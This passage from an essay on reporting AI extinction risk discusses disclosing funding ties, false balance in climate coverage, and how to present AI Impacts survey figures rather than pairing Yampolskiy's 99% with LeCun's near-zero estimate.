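Events since then support part of Weiss-Blatt's case. In April, the Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported on a gathering in Berkeley where people who normally make videos about romance novels, climate change or tech tips got advice on spreading the message that AI could wipe out humanity. Viewers of their later videos would have good reason to want to know about the event. But Weiss-Blatt may overstate how consistently reporters omit such ties. The explainer that called Yudkowsky "a young writer" had a section on who was behind the warnings, and nobody has counted how often reporters mention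 these ties.

Other critics would apply the disclosure to companies. Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, says the extinction story was "imposed by the AI industry itself". AlgorithmWatch compares the story with Musk's promotion of the hyperloop, a proposed system of passenger capsules in tubes. AlgorithmWatch says he used the hyperloop to disrupt plans for a high-speed railway in California.

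Neither Tallinn's money nor OpenAI's share price affects whether misalignment is possible. Weiss-Blatt comes close to forgetting this when she writes that the scenarios are "riddled with holes" but that their validity "hardly matters". Listing people's ties can easily become an excuse not to answer their arguments, and critics can do it selectively. Weiss-Blatt wrote *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* (2024) with Thierer and Barkley, who worked for two think tanks, the R Street Institute and the Abundance Institute, so a fair rule would require mentioning those ties too.

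Ties between people affect how strong their agreement is as evidence. Goldman argued that another expert's agreement adds evidence only if that expert reached the view at least partly independently. Coxon, Hubinger and Marks had all worked at Anthropic, where they could discuss the risk with each other. Agreement among three people with different employers, funders and friends would be stronger evidence, even if everyone were equally sincere. Agreement among critics who share a funder is likewise weaker evidence than agreement among critics who don't.

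A disclosed interest can also make a warning either more or less credible. Huamani told readers that Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public. Hall suspected that the warnings might be marketing for those sales, yet she also told the BBC that she would plead with investors to stay away. Coxon gave up shares that would have become his two months later, which weakens the usual suspicion that a warning serves the speaker's financial interest. Reporters therefore need to state the interest and let readers judge how it affects credibility. One clause is normally enough. Surveys need the same disclosure, because Open Philanthropy, which helped pay for AI Impacts' work, was part of the movement Weiss-Blatt describes and distributed Moskovitz's money.

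These three positions compete for space more than they conflict in principle. A short news story about risk should give the spread of expert opinion first, because that takes one sentence and corrects the largest error, and it can add the disclosure in a clause. A longer piece should spend most of its space on the speaker's argument. The lack of a university post then counts neither for nor against a speaker, and Yudkowsky gets more space than Musk because he has a detailed argument to examine.

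### False balance in climate reporting

False balance means giving two sides equal space when the evidence or the experts do not divide equally. *Balance as Bias* (2004), by Maxwell and Jules Boykoff, is the best-known study of it. They sampled 636 articles on global warming, published in four leading American newspapers between 1988 and 2002, to see how reporters treated the question of whether people were causing it. About 53% of the relevant articles gave roughly equal attention to human and natural causes, 35% presented both but emphasised human causes, and 6% presented only human causes.

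The reporters were following a normal professional rule of quoting both sides of a dispute. The rule works for an argument between two political parties, but it misled readers about the climate because one side was a small group and the other was nearly everyone who studied the subject. John Cook and colleagues later measured the agreement by reading the abstracts of almost 12,000 scientific papers. About a third took a position on the cause of recent warming, and 97% of those said that people were responsible.

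Newspaper coverage of climate science has since improved, though it took years. Lucy McAllister and colleagues examined 4,856 articles published between 2005 and 2019 in five English-speaking countries, and reported in 2021 that 90% represented the science accurately.

An experiment by the psychologist Derek Koehler, published in 2016, shows why false balance is hard to correct. He told people exactly how many experts on a panel took each side of a question. Some also read comments from one expert on each side. This group was worse at distinguishing questions on which the experts largely agreed from those on which they did not, even though they also had the exact count.

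Aart van Stekelenburg and colleagues (2022) combined 43 experiments on climate change, vaccination and genetically modified food. A single message about scientific consensus shifted people's estimates of how far scientists agree by about half a standard deviation, but shifted their own beliefs about the facts by only about an eighth of a standard deviation. Readers seem to treat expert opinion mainly as information about what experts think, and only secondarily as information about the world, which is a sensible way to treat a survey on AI risk too.

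### How far the comparison with climate applies

Climate scientists could compare temperature records with what natural causes and greenhouse gases would each produce, and surveys found that almost all of them reached the same conclusion. AI researchers are being asked for a forecast about machines that do not exist yet, and their estimates of the risk range from zero to near-certainty. A journalist who called LeCun the equivalent of a climate-change denier, or dismissed Hubinger as a crank, would be claiming an agreement that surveys of AI researchers do not show.

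A closer comparison is the question of how much the planet will eventually warm if carbon dioxide doubles. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change gave a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C, and a good reporter prints that range rather than choosing a scientist from each end. But physical evidence narrows the climate range, while the range for AI is mainly a collection of opinions. Printing the AI range shows readers how uncertain the experts are, but not where the truth probably lies.

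The lesson about false balance does apply to some narrower claims. "No serious AI researcher worries about extinction" is false, and an article that treats it as one side of an open debate misleads readers in the way the Boykoffs described. Near-certainty of catastrophe is also a minority position. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, no more than about one in twenty researchers gave a figure above 70%. An article that devotes half its space to such views gives them at least ten times their share. This can be justified if the article is about the argument, because the minority may turn out to be right, but readers need to know that it is a minority.

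Coverage of AI is also prone to the opposite mistake, which might be called false agreement. A list of nine experts who all expect disaster could leave a reader thinking that the field agrees. Adding LeCun at the end would help a little, but it would make the field look split into two camps, when most researchers belong to neither.

### Rewriting a sentence about 99% and zero

Suppose a newspaper prints this sentence:

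> Experts are divided over whether AI will wipe out humanity. Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance at 99%, while Yann LeCun says it is close to zero.

Both estimates are real, and both men are computer scientists with long careers, so checking their credentials would reveal no problem. But a reader could reasonably conclude that the field has split into two hostile halves, or that the true risk is probably around 50%.

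AI Impacts' figures for its general question give a different picture, and they show that the two men are not equally unusual. At least one respondent in twenty gave a probability of zero, so LeCun has a fair amount of company, whereas 99% is far above the 70% that marks the top of the middle nine-tenths of answers. The sentence could read:

In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, half put the risk of AI causing human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power at 5% or less, and 47% put it at 10% or more. Most of them therefore fall between Yann LeCun, who says the risk is close to zero, and Roman Yampolskiy, who says it is 99%.

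The new version is longer, and it also fixes the omission of disempowerment, which was part of the survey question. The next sentence should add that only 15% of those invited took part and that they answered before the events of 2026.

Koehler's experiment suggests that even this may not be enough if the article then quotes only LeCun and Yampolskiy at length. The reporter should also interview someone near the middle, such as Ana, the invented researcher who works on missed tumours and puts the risk at 5%, even though her view would make a less exciting headline. A newspaper could test whether including her helps by showing some readers the article with her and others the article without her, then asking both groups what share of AI researchers they think would put the risk above 50%.
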